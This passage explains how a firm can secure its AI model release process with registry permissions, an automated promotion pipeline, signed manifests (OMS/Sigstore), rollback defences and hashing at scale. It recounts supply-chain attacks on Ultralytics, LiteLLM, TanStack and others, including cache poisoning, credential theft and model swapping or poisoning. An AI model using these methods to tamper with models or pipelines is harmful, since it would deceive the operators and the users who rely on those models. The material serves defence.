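The registry server must also enforce the table of rights. NIST's *CVE-2026-2651 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US standards agency's database of software flaws, describes a missing permission check in MLflow. When the server handled file transfers itself, users could overwrite other users' model files, which let them poison a model or run their own code on machines that loaded it. At the firm, this flaw would have let anyone with an ordinary login overwrite versions, even if the table didn't grant them that right.

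GitLab's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 9 out of 10. NIST lists 3.10.0 as the fixed version, but its range of affected versions extends to a development release of 3.10.1. GitLab lists every version before the first release candidate of 3.11.0 as affected, so its range is the safer guide.

Another MLflow flaw affected the right to read. *PYSEC-2026-94* (2026), an entry in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, reports that users could download model files from experiments they had no permission to see. OSV rates its severity at 4.3, much lower than the overwriting flaw's, in part because it did not let anyone change the files.

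Attackers could exploit two other flaws without a valid account. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) reports that MLflow came with default login details that gave outsiders an administrator's rights. The developers fixed this in version 3.16.1, so upgrading only to 3.11.0 would leave a server exposed if it still used the default password. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Tracking Server Model Creation Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes an earlier flaw that let attackers run code on the server with the rights of its service account. They could therefore write to every bucket if that account could, as in AWS's example policy.

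Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a flaw in the software that customers use to upload models to Vertex AI, Google Cloud's machine-learning platform. According to Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle*, an outsider with no access to a customer's project could replace a model during its upload to the registry, and the outsider's code would run when the customer deployed the model. In Unit 42's test, the attacker had about 2.5 seconds to make the swap, and an automated program did so easily.

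Google completed its fixes in April 2026. Two months earlier, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* had reported a similar flaw in a related part of Vertex AI that let outsiders steal or poison models. Google had corrected that earlier flaw in version 1.133.0 of its software, but Unit 42 found the upload flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0. Comparing the model's digests before and after the upload would have revealed the swap.

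Separate stores limit what an attacker can do with flaws like these. Suppose the firm's development registry ran a version of MLflow with the overwriting flaw. Anyone with a login could replace the files of version 42 before or after its tests. Version 41 would stay intact if its files were in a separate production account that the MLflow server could not write to.

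## Letting only an automated pipeline promote models

At the firm, only the promotion pipeline normally moves the "production" alias. Engineers can propose version 42, test it and approve it, but none of them can log in to the registry and release it. Microsoft's *End-to-end governance in Azure when using CI/CD* gives similar advice for cloud systems in general. It recommends that companies keep direct access to a minimum and have people work through purpose-built pipelines with checks, except in special cases such as experiments and fixing faults.

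### The promotion of version 42

Training has finished, the registry has assigned the number 42, and a trainer asks the pipeline to promote the new version.

1. The pipeline reads every file of version 42, computes its SHA-256 digest and lists the digests in a manifest. It then computes a digest of the manifest itself. That single value now identifies the candidate, and every later step refers to it as well as to the number 42.
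2. The test server downloads the files, compares each one with the manifest and loads the model. The test program puts a few thousand past questions to it and saves the scores together with the manifest's digest in an attestation, which is a signed statement about the artefact.
3. The pipeline compares the scores with rules that the firm wrote beforehand and keeps in its code repository. The rules might require 92% correct answers, no fall of more than one point from version 41 in any language, and a reviewed chat template. If version 42 breaks a rule, the run ends here.
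4. Two people who did not train the model look at the scores and at the differences between the templates and configuration files of versions 41 and 42. Each of them approves the manifest's digest.
5. A signing service, which has its own service account, checks that the scores and both approvals refer to the same digest. It then signs a release record containing the digest, the scores, the rules in force and the approvers' names.
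6. The pipeline computes the files' digests again. If they still match, it requests a credential that lasts a few minutes and permits only one action, moving this alias. It moves the alias from 41 to 42, and the credential expires.
7. The pipeline adds an entry to a log that it cannot edit afterwards. The entry gives the time, the old and new versions, the digest and the run that made the change. Failed attempts go into the same log.

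The credential in step 6 is short-lived because a permanent one would be more useful to a thief. Someone who copied a permanent credential in March could still use it in October, even if the firm had since fixed the weakness that let them in but never noticed the theft.

### If the files change before the release

Suppose the tests finish on Monday evening and the approvers read the results on Tuesday morning. Overnight, a trainer corrects a mistake in version 42's stored chat template. If the approvals refer only to "version 42", the pipeline moves the alias on Tuesday and customers get a template that nobody has tested. An attacker could use the same interval to replace the weights. Chaudhuri and colleagues include this among the risks of AI development. They say a team may deploy a model that nobody has adequately evaluated because it received a different model from the one it expected.

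An add-only registry should prevent both changes, but a flaw in the registry software or direct access to the file store can still allow them. The second set of digests in step 6 does not depend on the registry's permissions. If any file has changed since Monday, the digests differ and the pipeline stops.

The pipeline has to compute the first digests before it runs the tests. If it computed them only when it was ready to sign, it would read the altered files, sign them and attach Monday's scores. The signature would be valid, and anyone who checked it later would conclude that version 42 had passed its tests.

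If engineers quantise a model after its evaluation, the new files have different digests, so the pipeline treats them as a new candidate and tests them again.

The serving systems have to compare the model's files with the signed digest every time they load the model, because a server that restarts may download the files again long after the pipeline checked them.

### Why nobody promotes by hand

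The firm could instead give three senior engineers the right to promote models and a written checklist. Each of them could then release a model alone, and so could anyone who stole one of their passwords. An engineer in a hurry could skip the slowest test. The record of each release would depend on what the engineer remembered to write down.

The pipeline removes these choices. It does not request the credential until two people have approved the digest, it runs every test the rules require, and it writes the same fields to the log each time. If customers later complain about version 42, an investigator can find the exact files, scores and approvers without relying on anyone's memory.

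Barring manual promotion also makes misuse easier to notice, because a malicious change to the alias can no longer pass for one of the changes engineers routinely make by hand. The firm can raise an alarm whenever the alias changes without a successful pipeline run, or whenever any account other than the pipeline's changes it.

However, the pipeline runs only the tests that somebody has written, so a targeted edit like PoisonGPT's can still pass. The two approvers can also sign off without reading anything, and are more likely to if the approval page shows only a version number and a green tick.

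### Approving a release and carrying it out

In the firm's sequence, the approvers decide whether to release version 42 and the pipeline carries out their decision. Approvers have no credential that can move the alias, while the pipeline holds one briefly but cannot approve a release itself. An intruder who takes over one approver's account still needs a second approval and a model that passes the tests.

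Some registries combine approval and promotion in one step, as Amazon's ready-made SageMaker templates do with the approval status. A firm using those templates could collect human approvals elsewhere and let only the pipeline set that status.

The main package registry for JavaScript, npm, began to separate uploading a package from releasing it in May 2026. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes how a pipeline uploads the finished package to a queue, where nobody can install it until a human maintainer approves it. The maintainer must use two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Owners can also limit a pipeline to uploading to the queue, so that npm rejects any attempt it makes to publish directly.

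Uploading to the queue needs no second factor and works with any kind of access token, according to InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* (2026), so automated builds run as before. A person then has to approve the release. npm's *Staged publishing* describes approval by "a maintainer", so one person who controls both the code and an approving account could still release a package alone. The firm's rule is stricter because it requires two approvers who did not train the model.

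### Google's Binary Authorization for Borg

Google has applied rules like these to its own software for years. Its Borg system starts and manages programs in Google's data centres, running hundreds of thousands of jobs. Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) checks whether a job meets its service's rules before Borg starts it.

Google first conceived BAB to protect against insiders, according to Chaudhuri and colleagues. The members of a development team know and trust one another, but as an organisation grows, someone in it is more likely to tamper with code or data. An outsider may also take over an employee's computer and use that employee's rights. Google wanted to prevent "unilateral access", so that no single person could change production code without approval. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* points out that this also protects against mistakes, because the limit applies whether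 the person is malicious, has lost control of an account or received access by accident.

Each service at Google has an identity, much like a service account, which its jobs use to reach data and other services. The service's owners write a policy stating what may run under that identity. By default, Google requires three things:

- Engineers can trace the program back to human-readable source code, which Google keeps for at least 18 months.
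- The build system made the program from code in a specified place in the source repository, which generally means that another engineer had reviewed it.
- The job's settings went through the same review as the code.

Changing a policy is itself a code change that needs review. Otherwise, an engineer whose program failed the policy could relax it.

When somebody submits a job, Borg's central controller queries BAB to check whether the job complies. If so, the controller issues a certificate that the job can use to prove its identity. If not, the job does not start, even if the person submitting it is otherwise authorised to run that service. A separate process checks running jobs at least once a day and notifies the owners of any that no longer comply.

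BAB therefore checks the program where it runs. The firm's sequence, as described so far, only controls who can move the alias, and a database administrator could still edit the alias directly. The firm could copy Google by having each server check for a valid release record before it receives the credentials to serve customers. If somebody moved the alias by hand, the server would then refuse the model. The server's settings need the same protection as the code, because anyone who can edit them could switch off the check.

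Google (2019) gives no figures for attacks that BAB has stopped. It does report that the company used to check by hand whether its financial reporting systems met legal requirements, and that automating such checks saved time and covered more systems. Google Cloud later offered customers a similar product, which blocks software from deployment until it passes the required checks.

Most teams at Google already used the same source repository, review process and build system, so there was one natural place for the check. Many AI teams have no such place, because model training is often a series of improvised steps across several systems. Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that even Google's engineers introduced the protections in small steps. A firm could begin by letting only the pipeline move the alias, and add the check at the servers later.

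### An attack through the pipeline: Ultralytics

A pipeline that alone can release models is an obvious target. In December 2024, attackers compromised the release process of Ultralytics, a US company that makes the YOLO image-recognition models and distributes its software through PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. According to TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack*, users who installed the first compromised version unknowingly ran XMRig, a program that uses the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency. The attackers added code to the package and did not need to change any model weights.

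Ultralytics built and released the package with GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts called workflows in response to events in a code repository. One workflow started whenever anyone proposed a change to the code, and its pull_request_target setting made it run with the repository's own permissions even if the proposal came from a stranger. The attacker submitted a proposal that made the workflow run the attacker's commands.

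*GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026) explains that those commands could not reach the publishing credentials. Instead, they altered a cache, a store of files that one run saves to speed up later runs. When the genuine release workflow loaded files from the cache, it ran the attacker's code while building the package and then published the result.

PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes two rounds of malicious Ultralytics releases. Public logs and signed build records showed that the first round came through the existing workflow. In the second, the attacker published directly with an API token, a long-lived password for programs. The token was still available to the workflow, possibly because Ultralytics had not revoked it after switching to short-lived credentials.

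PyPI lists the affected versions as 8.3.41, 8.3.42, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 but does not match them to the two rounds. *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* attributes two versions to the poisoned workflow. The workflow round came first, so very probably the pipeline released 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, and the token was used to publish 8.3.45 and 8.3.46.

The first round carried valid signed records because the genuine workflow had produced it. William Woodruff of the security company Trail of Bits, whose analysis PyPI relied on, told the developers that nobody had bypassed the signing step. In comments that Socket quotes, he says the records helped the investigation by giving a signed time and an exact reference to the source code, which supported the theory of a poisoned cache. The second round had no such records and no matching activity in the repository, so software that required a record from the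 expected workflow would have rejected those two versions.

Woodruff did not consider the attack sophisticated. Experts had publicly documented that kind of weakness since at least 2021, and the same component had contained a similar flaw earlier in the year.

The first round is a reason for the firm to keep the training job and the promotion pipeline apart. They should have separate service accounts and share no cache or working folder, so that an intruder in the training job cannot run code in the pipeline. This separation would not have been enough at Ultralytics, because a clean publishing job would still have published the poisoned package from the build. A person or a test also had to detect the mining program.

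The second round was a manual promotion. Ultralytics had a pipeline with short-lived credentials, but an old token still let someone bypass it. When the firm introduces its own pipeline, it has to find and revoke every older credential that can move the alias, including those in forgotten scripts.

### Stolen credentials in 2026

In a similar theft in March 2026, attackers stole credentials through a workflow component of the security scanner Trivy and used them to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models. They exploited the same pull_request_target setting, according to Trail of Bits' *We hardened zizmor's GitHub Actions static analyzer* (2026).

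According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first user reported the malware 1 hour and 19 minutes after its upload, and PyPI blocked it after 2 hours and 32 minutes. By then it had more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. Servers that load whatever model a "production" alias points to are exposed in much the same way.

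LiteLLM has since switched to short-lived credentials, as PyPI recommends. But an attacker already inside the pipeline can use a short-lived credential before it expires. This happened on 11 May 2026 to TanStack, a set of widely used JavaScript packages. According to SLSA (2026), the attack began like the one on Ultralytics, with a stranger's proposed code change and a poisoned cache. This time, code from the cache searched the memory of the machine running the release workflow, found the workflow's temporary credential and used it to publish packages directly. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers published 84 malicious versions in six minutes.

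TanStack's tests detected a problem, and both workflow runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, but the attacker's code had already used the stolen credential to publish them. The workflow was written to publish only after the tests, but other code running in it could access the credential, so the attacker's code could publish without waiting for them.

The firm's sequence avoids this weakness only if the credential in step 6 does not exist during the earlier steps. The code that trains, loads or tests a model should run on machines that cannot request the credential, separate from those that run the code that moves the alias. SLSA likewise recommends preventing the build from accessing the signing identity. It also suggests an alarm whenever a failed run publishes a package, which would have revealed this attack within minutes.

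The staging feature that npm made generally available eleven days later would probably have limited the damage as well. If the workflow had only been able to add packages to the queue, the attacker would have needed a maintainer to approve them, and 84 unexpected versions would have been hard to miss.

The malware spread from TanStack to more than 170 packages, including some from the French AI company Mistral AI, and also reached OpenAI. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to TanStack supply chain cyber attack*, the attack affected two employees' devices and exposed a small number of credentials, and OpenAI restricted parts of its deployment workflows in response. In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone had altered its software, but said it was replacing the certificates that show its Mac applications are genuine.

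### The people who can edit the pipeline

Anyone who can change the pipeline's instructions can delete the tests, lower the pass mark or add a line that promotes a model of their choice. If trainers maintain the pipeline, they can therefore promote models even though they don't have that right in the firm's table.

Such an attack targeted Red Hat's JavaScript packages on 1 June 2026. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, the attacker took over a maintainer's account and wrote a fake release workflow. The account could not quietly change the main branch, the protected copy of the code, so the attacker put the workflow on temporary branches, where that protection did not apply. The workflow obtained real publishing credentials and released more than 30 packages containing malware.

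Attackers can also change what the workflow releases without changing the workflow itself. In July 2026, attackers stole an automated account's token from AsyncAPI, an open-source project, and pushed malicious code to branches from which the project published automatically. The project's genuine workflow then published the code (Microsoft, 2026). A stable release with the same malicious payload followed the first test release 24 minutes later. A push to one of these branches was enough to trigger publication, so nobody had to approve either release.

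Microsoft warns in its guidance that automation can become an unintended back door, because pipelines often have powerful identities and carry out whatever their instructions contain. It recommends several protections that would suit the firm:

- Engineers review each other's changes to the pipeline code, and at least two people approve every change.
- Only named pipelines can use the production credential, and only when they run from the protected branch.
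- The development and production environments have separate service identities.
- The pipeline's role excludes destructive actions that it does not need, such as removing locks that prevent deletion.

The second measure addresses the method used against Red Hat. The firm's registry issues the alias credential only to the reviewed pipeline file on the main branch, so a copy of the file on any other branch does not receive it, whatever the copy contains.

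The firm should also require this review for changes to the pass marks, the test questions and the list of approvers. Otherwise, a trainer could get version 42 promoted without editing the pipeline, by adding two friends to the list or removing the questions that the model gets wrong.

Somebody still has to run the service that enforces the branch rules and issues the credentials. SLSA makes this point about GitHub, where developers can get stronger protection by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own. This removes the need to trust every developer, but whoever controls the shared workflow must still be trusted. Likewise, the firm replaces many people who could release a model with a few who could subvert the pipeline. This is an improvement if the firm watches those few closely and requires two of them for any change.

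### Rollback and emergency access

Suppose version 42 starts giving the wrong refund terms on a Saturday night. A full promotion takes hours, but the firm needs to restore version 41 within minutes.

Version 41 has already passed the whole sequence and has a signed release record, so the pipeline can roll back to it without new tests or approvals. The engineer on duty gives a reason, and the pipeline checks version 41's files against their signed digest, moves the alias to it, and logs the change. The servers then have to reload.

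The right to roll back lets one person change the production model alone, so the firm has to limit which versions that person can restore. Otherwise, an attacker with this right could bring back a version that the firm had withdrawn because of a security fault. If the pipeline accepts only the previous production version, and only while its approval stands, the worst a rogue engineer can do is restore a model that customers were using recently.

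A rollback does not help if version 41 has the same fault or the pipeline has broken down. In such cases, Google's engineers can set an emergency flag that overrides BAB and lets them run unreviewed code, but they must justify it in writing. BAB logs the job's details with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. The daily check then looks for jobs started this way, so that an emergency change does not become permanent unnoticed.

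Google's description does not mention a second person's approval before the override. The process relies on the log and the notifications to expose misuse afterwards. The firm's table of rights is stricter, because administrators need a second person's approval to move the alias in an emergency. This rule can delay an emergency change if nobody answers the phone, but without it a malicious model could do a great deal of harm before Monday's review of the log.

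The emergency credential should expire after a few hours, and using it should send an alert that the recipients cannot cancel. The firm should also track how often staff use it. If they use it every week, they are promoting models by hand again, probably because the normal sequence is too slow.

### Research teams and speed

The pipeline controls only the production alias, so researchers, who may produce dozens of versions in a week, do not have to wait for two approvals each time. Trainers can register versions through the training job, compare them and discard them without anyone's permission. The firm could also give them a second alias, "research", to move as they like, as long as only test servers without customer data load models through it.

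Google and Microsoft make similar distinctions. Google applies fewer controls to development and testing jobs that have no access to sensitive data. The example company in Microsoft's guidance gives all developers extensive rights outside production, to encourage experimentation, but gives only administrators those rights in production.

The distinction is harder to apply when researchers want to try a model on 1% of real customers. Those customers can receive harmful answers, so the trial is a release and belongs in the pipeline. The firm could write lighter rules for it, with a shorter test and a single approver, and limit how many customers the trial may reach and for how long. Google's precedent is little help in writing these rules. Google acknowledges that human review before deployment does not suit the iterative development of machine-learning code and says it uses alternative controls,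 but does not specify them in its account.

Full releases take longer through the pipeline than by hand, mostly because people have to approve them. The tests take the same time whoever starts them. A rota of approvers with an agreed response time would remove much of the remaining delay and give engineers less reason to use the emergency credential.

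## Hashing, signing and checking model files

The firm's pipeline identifies version 42 by the digest of its manifest, and its signing service puts that digest in a signed release record. This protects customers only if the servers check the files they load.

### Why a model needs a manifest

A hash function takes one string of bytes, but version 42 consists of dozens of files. The firm could join the files end to end in alphabetical order and hash the result, but the digest would cover only the files' contents, not their names. An attacker could rename the chat template from "chat_template.jinja" to "chat_template.jinja.old" without changing the order of the files or the digest. A server that looked for the original name would find nothing and might use a default template instead.

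Packing the files into one archive would preserve their names. However, a mismatch would not show which file had changed, and anyone checking the chat template would have to hash all the weights too. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) adds that even a small correction would force the publisher to sign and distribute the whole package again.

If the firm instead signed each file separately, an attacker could combine files from different versions. For example, the attacker could put the chat template from version 38 beside the weights from version 41, and both signatures would still be valid.

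A manifest lists the path and digest of every file in a model. The firm signs only this list, which is a few kilobytes long, but the signature covers every file because changing a file changes its digest. When a server checks the files against the manifest, it can identify any that don't match. If the trainers correct the chat template, the firm has to rehash only that file before signing the new manifest. A quantised copy needs its own manifest.

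*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), also recommends signing a manifest rather than each file separately. It suggests writing the manifest in a fixed format, so that the same files always produce the same text and therefore the same digest. Other records, such as the firm's test results, can then use that digest to refer to the whole model.

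### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a program for signing models. Two months later, it published the signature format as a specification called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one OMS signature can cover a model's weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets.

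An OMS signature has four layers, each inside the next:

1. The file digests. The program hashes every file in the model's folder with SHA-256 or a similar function called BLAKE2.
2. The in-toto statement. This is an open format for statements about software. It lists each file's path and digest, so it serves as the manifest, and it has room for other details such as a description of the model.
3. The signed envelope. It holds the statement and the signature together, so that nobody has to keep track of two files. The format is called DSSE, for Dead Simple Signing Envelope.
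4. The Sigstore bundle. This outer layer adds what a recipient needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate.

Signing produces a small file, normally called "model.sig", that the publisher stores beside the model. The publisher does not have to alter or repackage the model. CoSAI prefers this to putting signatures inside model files, because every new file format would then need its own way of holding them.

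Red Hat demonstrated the format on Granite 3.2, an open model from IBM. After signing the model, Red Hat deleted its configuration file and ran the check again. The weights were intact, but the check failed because the manifest listed the missing file.

### Stored keys, certificates and short-lived keys

OMS works with several kinds of key. The simplest is a stored key pair. The firm generates the pair once, keeps the private key and gives the public key to its servers. Anyone who copies the private key can sign models as the firm until every server stops accepting that key, and the firm may never notice the theft. A hardware device that signs on request but never releases the key makes copying much harder, although an intruder who can send requests to the device can still obtain signatures.

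A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named organisation. If a certificate authority issues it, the servers only have to trust that authority, and the firm can replace its key without updating each server. Certificates expire, and an authority can revoke one early, but the firm still has to protect a private key for months or years. OMS also accepts self-signed certificates, which the key's owner issues without an authority, but Red Hat warns that many organisations' security policies discourage these.

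Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues set out its procedure, which would work like this at the firm:

1. The signing service logs in to an identity provider and receives a token that proves its identity.
2. It creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio issues a certificate that links the key to the service's identity and typically lasts ten minutes.
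4. The service signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.
5. Rekor returns proof that the entry is in the log. The service no longer needs the private key and can delete it.

Rekor builds a Merkle tree by hashing its log entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single value remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, Rekor supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the recipient recomputes the final value. Each level has half as many hashes as the one below, so a log with a billion entries needs a proof of only about 30 hashes.

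People can check the signature long after the certificate has expired, because the log shows when the service signed.

| | Stored key | Key with a certificate | Short-lived key and public log |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm must protect | The private key, indefinitely | The private key, until the certificate expires | Access to the signing identity |
| What the server must trust | Its copy of the public key | The certificate authority | Sigstore and the identity provider |
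| What a thief can do | Sign until every server rejects the key | Sign until the certificate expires or the authority revokes it | Sign while in control of the identity |
| Public record of each signature | No | No | Yes |

Short-lived keys would not stop an intruder inside the pipeline. TanStack's attackers stole a temporary credential from a running workflow, and an intruder who did the same here could sign a model in the firm's name. But if the servers accept only signatures that appear in the log, the intruder must leave a public record. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the log as a safeguard against a rogue insider who tries to pass off a model as the company's own.

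The log helps only if somebody reads it. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, the signing program's download page, advises signers to watch for entries under their own identity. The firm could compare each of these entries with its pipeline's log and raise an alarm when a signature has no matching run.

A public log also lets outsiders see when the firm signs models. Maruseac and colleagues note that OMS supports private Sigstore services, which would hide the timing, but the firm would then have to protect the log from its own administrators. Sigstore recommends its short-lived keys as the default for every machine-learning pipeline, but they suit publishers who don't know their users. The firm's servers check only the firm's own models, so a certificate and a hardware device would work almost as well, provided the firm keeps a separate log of every signature.

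### Checks before loading

A server should confirm five things before it loads a model:

1. The signature on the manifest is valid.
2. The signer is the firm's signing service.
3. Every file in the manifest is present and matches its digest.
4. The model's folder contains no files that the manifest leaves out.
5. The manifest is the one that the firm currently approves for production.

The server must check that a signature comes from the expected signer, because anyone can make a valid signature. An attacker could replace the model, sign the replacement and put their own certificate in the bundle. To verify a signature, the signing program therefore requires the expected identity and the identity provider that vouches for it. IBM, for example, tells users of its signed Granite models to check for a particular IBM address.

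Unlisted files are dangerous because many loaders pick up any file with the right name. If a model keeps its chat template inside another file, an attacker might add a separate template that the loader uses instead, without changing any file listed in the manifest. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, publishers themselves often add templates and descriptive files after signing. Sigstore's *Releases* lists an option that makes the signing program ignore such files. The option is convenient for someone who keeps notes in the model's folder, but the firm's servers should never use it.

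The server must finish checking before it loads anything, since some formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code during loading. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) presents a Python library that works in this order. The library also compares the server's software environment with a record made when the model was saved, because matching file digests would not reveal a change in the environment.

Modelstamp can protect its records with a secret key that the producer and the checker share. Anyone who can check such a record can also forge one, so a shared key suits a small team better than a firm with hundreds of servers. The exposed key in AWS's SageMaker library was also a shared key.

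A server also needs a rule for checks that it cannot complete. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* includes a proposed design for KServe, an open-source system that runs models. In the proposal's strict mode, a server does not start if the signature is missing, if the server cannot reach the services it needs for the check, or if the checking program crashes. Otherwise an attacker who controls the file store could avoid the check by deleting the signature. Strict mode does let the same attacker stop new servers from starting, which the proposal treats as the lesser harm. The proposal also has a mode that only issues warnings, meant as a temporary step for companies with many unsigned models.

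Someone could still alter the files after they are checked but before they are loaded. In KServe, the files stay in a folder that several programs on the same server may share. If the program that runs the model restarts by itself, it reads the folder again without a new check. The proposal reduces this risk by giving that program read-only access, but another program could still write to the folder. A safer method is to hash the data as the server reads it into memory, so the server checks the same bytes it loads.

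When a model passes all five checks, the firm knows where the files came from and that nobody has changed them since they were signed, but not whether the model is safe. Huynh and Hardouin could have signed PoisonGPT under their own names, and the signature would have been valid. CoSAI notes that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on its training.

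### Old versions with valid signatures

Suppose the firm withdrew version 38 in the spring because the model sometimes told customers about other people's orders. The firm's signature on that version is still valid. In the autumn, an attacker with write access to the file store copies version 38's files, manifest and signature over those of version 41. The signer is correct, every file matches the manifest, and the folder contains no extra files. A server that skips the fifth check will load a model with a fault the attacker already knows how to exploit.

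*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* calls this a rollback attack, a term from work on secure software updates. It also warns that an attacker could substitute a different model signed by the same organisation. At the firm, the substitute might be an internal coding model that nobody has tested on customers.

The KServe proposal has two defences. An operator can write the expected digest into the service's settings, so that the server rejects anything else, or the server can require the signed statement to name the expected model and, where available, the version. The proposal leaves open how a server should tell whether a signed version is still current. It also assumes that the service's settings are trustworthy.

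At the firm, servers should get the expected digest from a short statement that the pipeline signs whenever it moves the alias. The statement identifies the manifest in production and includes a serial number and an expiry time. Servers reject a statement if it has expired or if its serial number is lower than one they have already seen. The registry's database should not be the only source, because an administrator could edit the digest there. The release record is not enough either, because version 38 also has one.

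Giving each statement a serial number, as well as the model's version number, lets the firm go back to an earlier model. When the pipeline moves the alias from version 42 to version 41, it signs a new statement with a higher serial number, and the servers accept it. If the servers refused every lower version number, they would also refuse legitimate rollbacks.

The expiry time limits how long an attacker can keep servers on an old model by blocking new statements. If the pipeline renews the statement every day, the attacker can delay an update by a day at most. A newly installed server has not seen any serial numbers, so an attacker could still give it yesterday's statement until that statement expires. A shorter expiry time would reduce this risk, but servers could then fail to start if the signing service were down for a few hours.

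### The cost of hashing

A model with 700 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 1.4 terabytes. A program that reads and hashes 2 gigabytes a second needs 700 seconds, or nearly 12 minutes, to hash it. Ten such programs running in parallel need 70 seconds.

The storage must then supply 20 gigabytes a second, and the readers must be able to divide the work. SHA-256 processes a file in order, because each step depends on the result of the previous one, so two readers cannot share a file. They can take different files from the manifest. For very large files, the signing program can also cut a file into n chunks, C₁ to Cₙ, and hash the list of their digests:

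H(H(C₁) ‖ H(C₂) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining end to end. The chunks are 1 gigabyte by default. The result differs from the file's ordinary digest and depends on the chunk size, so the signer and the server have to use the same chunk size.

Meiklejohn and colleagues timed this method on a machine with 128 virtual processors. Hashing a 1-terabyte file took 800 seconds, which was 19% of the time the machine had taken to save it. Hashing the complete 2,276-gigabyte Llama-3.1-405B repository took 1,941 seconds. At that rate, the 1.4-terabyte model would take about 20 minutes.

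Smaller models were much faster to hash. Gemma-7b, at 48 gigabytes, took less than two seconds, because the machine could read much of the data from its memory. Once the files exceeded the machine's 240 gigabytes of memory, the disk became the bottleneck. Reading and hashing the files took almost all of the time. Signing added about half a second, and checking the signature took about 6 milliseconds.

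Checking speed also depends on the software. Dhekne's library checked a 1-gibibyte file in 3.3 seconds, or about 307 mebibytes a second. At that speed, the 1.4-terabyte model would take over an hour, so a tool that works well for small models may be too slow for large ones.

A server that has to download the model anyway can hash the data as it arrives. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* compared this with hashing after the download:

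| Method | Time for 14 GB | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 190.3 s | 2,220 s |
| Hashing during the download | 190.4 s | 2,220 s |
| Hashing after the download | 203.6 s | 3,407 s |

Hashing the larger model after the download added 53% to the time because the computer had to read everything from the disk again. Hashing during the download added almost nothing, since the processor could hash the data much faster than it arrived. The test machine had a slow disk, and the 140 gigabytes arrived at only about 63 megabytes a second. At several gigabytes a second, one processor core might not keep up, and the firm would need several readers.

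### Hashing on graphics processors

Large models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform thousands of calculations at once. Two papers from October 2025 propose hashing the weights on the GPU too. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) checks the weights after they reach the GPU's memory, which catches tampering in storage or on the way to the GPU. It also works with systems that bypass the main processor and send data straight from storage to the GPU.

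Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and assigns each block to one of the GPU's many threads. It then combines the digests in a Merkle tree, as Rekor does with its log entries. A model's layers usually lie scattered across the GPU's memory, so Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways of reading them:

- Copying all the layers into one continuous block is simple but needs as much extra memory as the model itself.
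- Hashing each layer separately is usually slower but gives a digest for each layer, which helps when later training changes only some of them.
- Hashing the layers where they lie, with a table of their locations, was the fastest in most tests and needed little extra memory. For the largest model this was 54 megabytes, compared with 8.6 gigabytes for copying.

On one NVIDIA graphics card, hashing the layers in place was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on the main processor. The highest figure is for SHA-3, a newer hash function. For SHA-256, which the firm uses, the card was at most 30 times as fast, because modern processors have special instructions for it. The A100, a data-centre GPU, was up to 52 times as fast.

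These comparisons may overstate the GPU's advantage in practice. The main processor hashed each model in sequence, but the OpenSSF program can use many processor cores at once. The largest model tested, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion weights and fits on one GPU. A 1.4-terabyte model would need at least 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. These GPUs could hash their shares of the model at the same time, but Gan and Ghodsi did not test this. Sentry also supports only NVIDIA GPUs.

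Sentry hashes a model's weights, not its configuration or chat template, so the firm would still need a manifest for the other files. It also checks the weights after a program has loaded them, which is too late if the file format can run code during loading.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes a similar design from Intel Labs, meant to work on GPUs from different manufacturers. It computes SHA-256 and SHA-384 digests on the GPU and joins them in a Merkle tree, so when part of a model changes, the system only has to recompute the affected branches. If a model is too large for the GPU's memory, the system processes it in pieces.

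Spoczynski and Melara say the time for a typical 100-gigabyte model falls from minutes to seconds, a much less precise result than Gan and Ghodsi's. Spoczynski and Melara also estimate that a company with 10,000 model variants of 50 gigabytes each would need 50 to 100 hours to hash them all on one CPU. At 2 gigabytes a second, it would take 69 hours, which is within that range.

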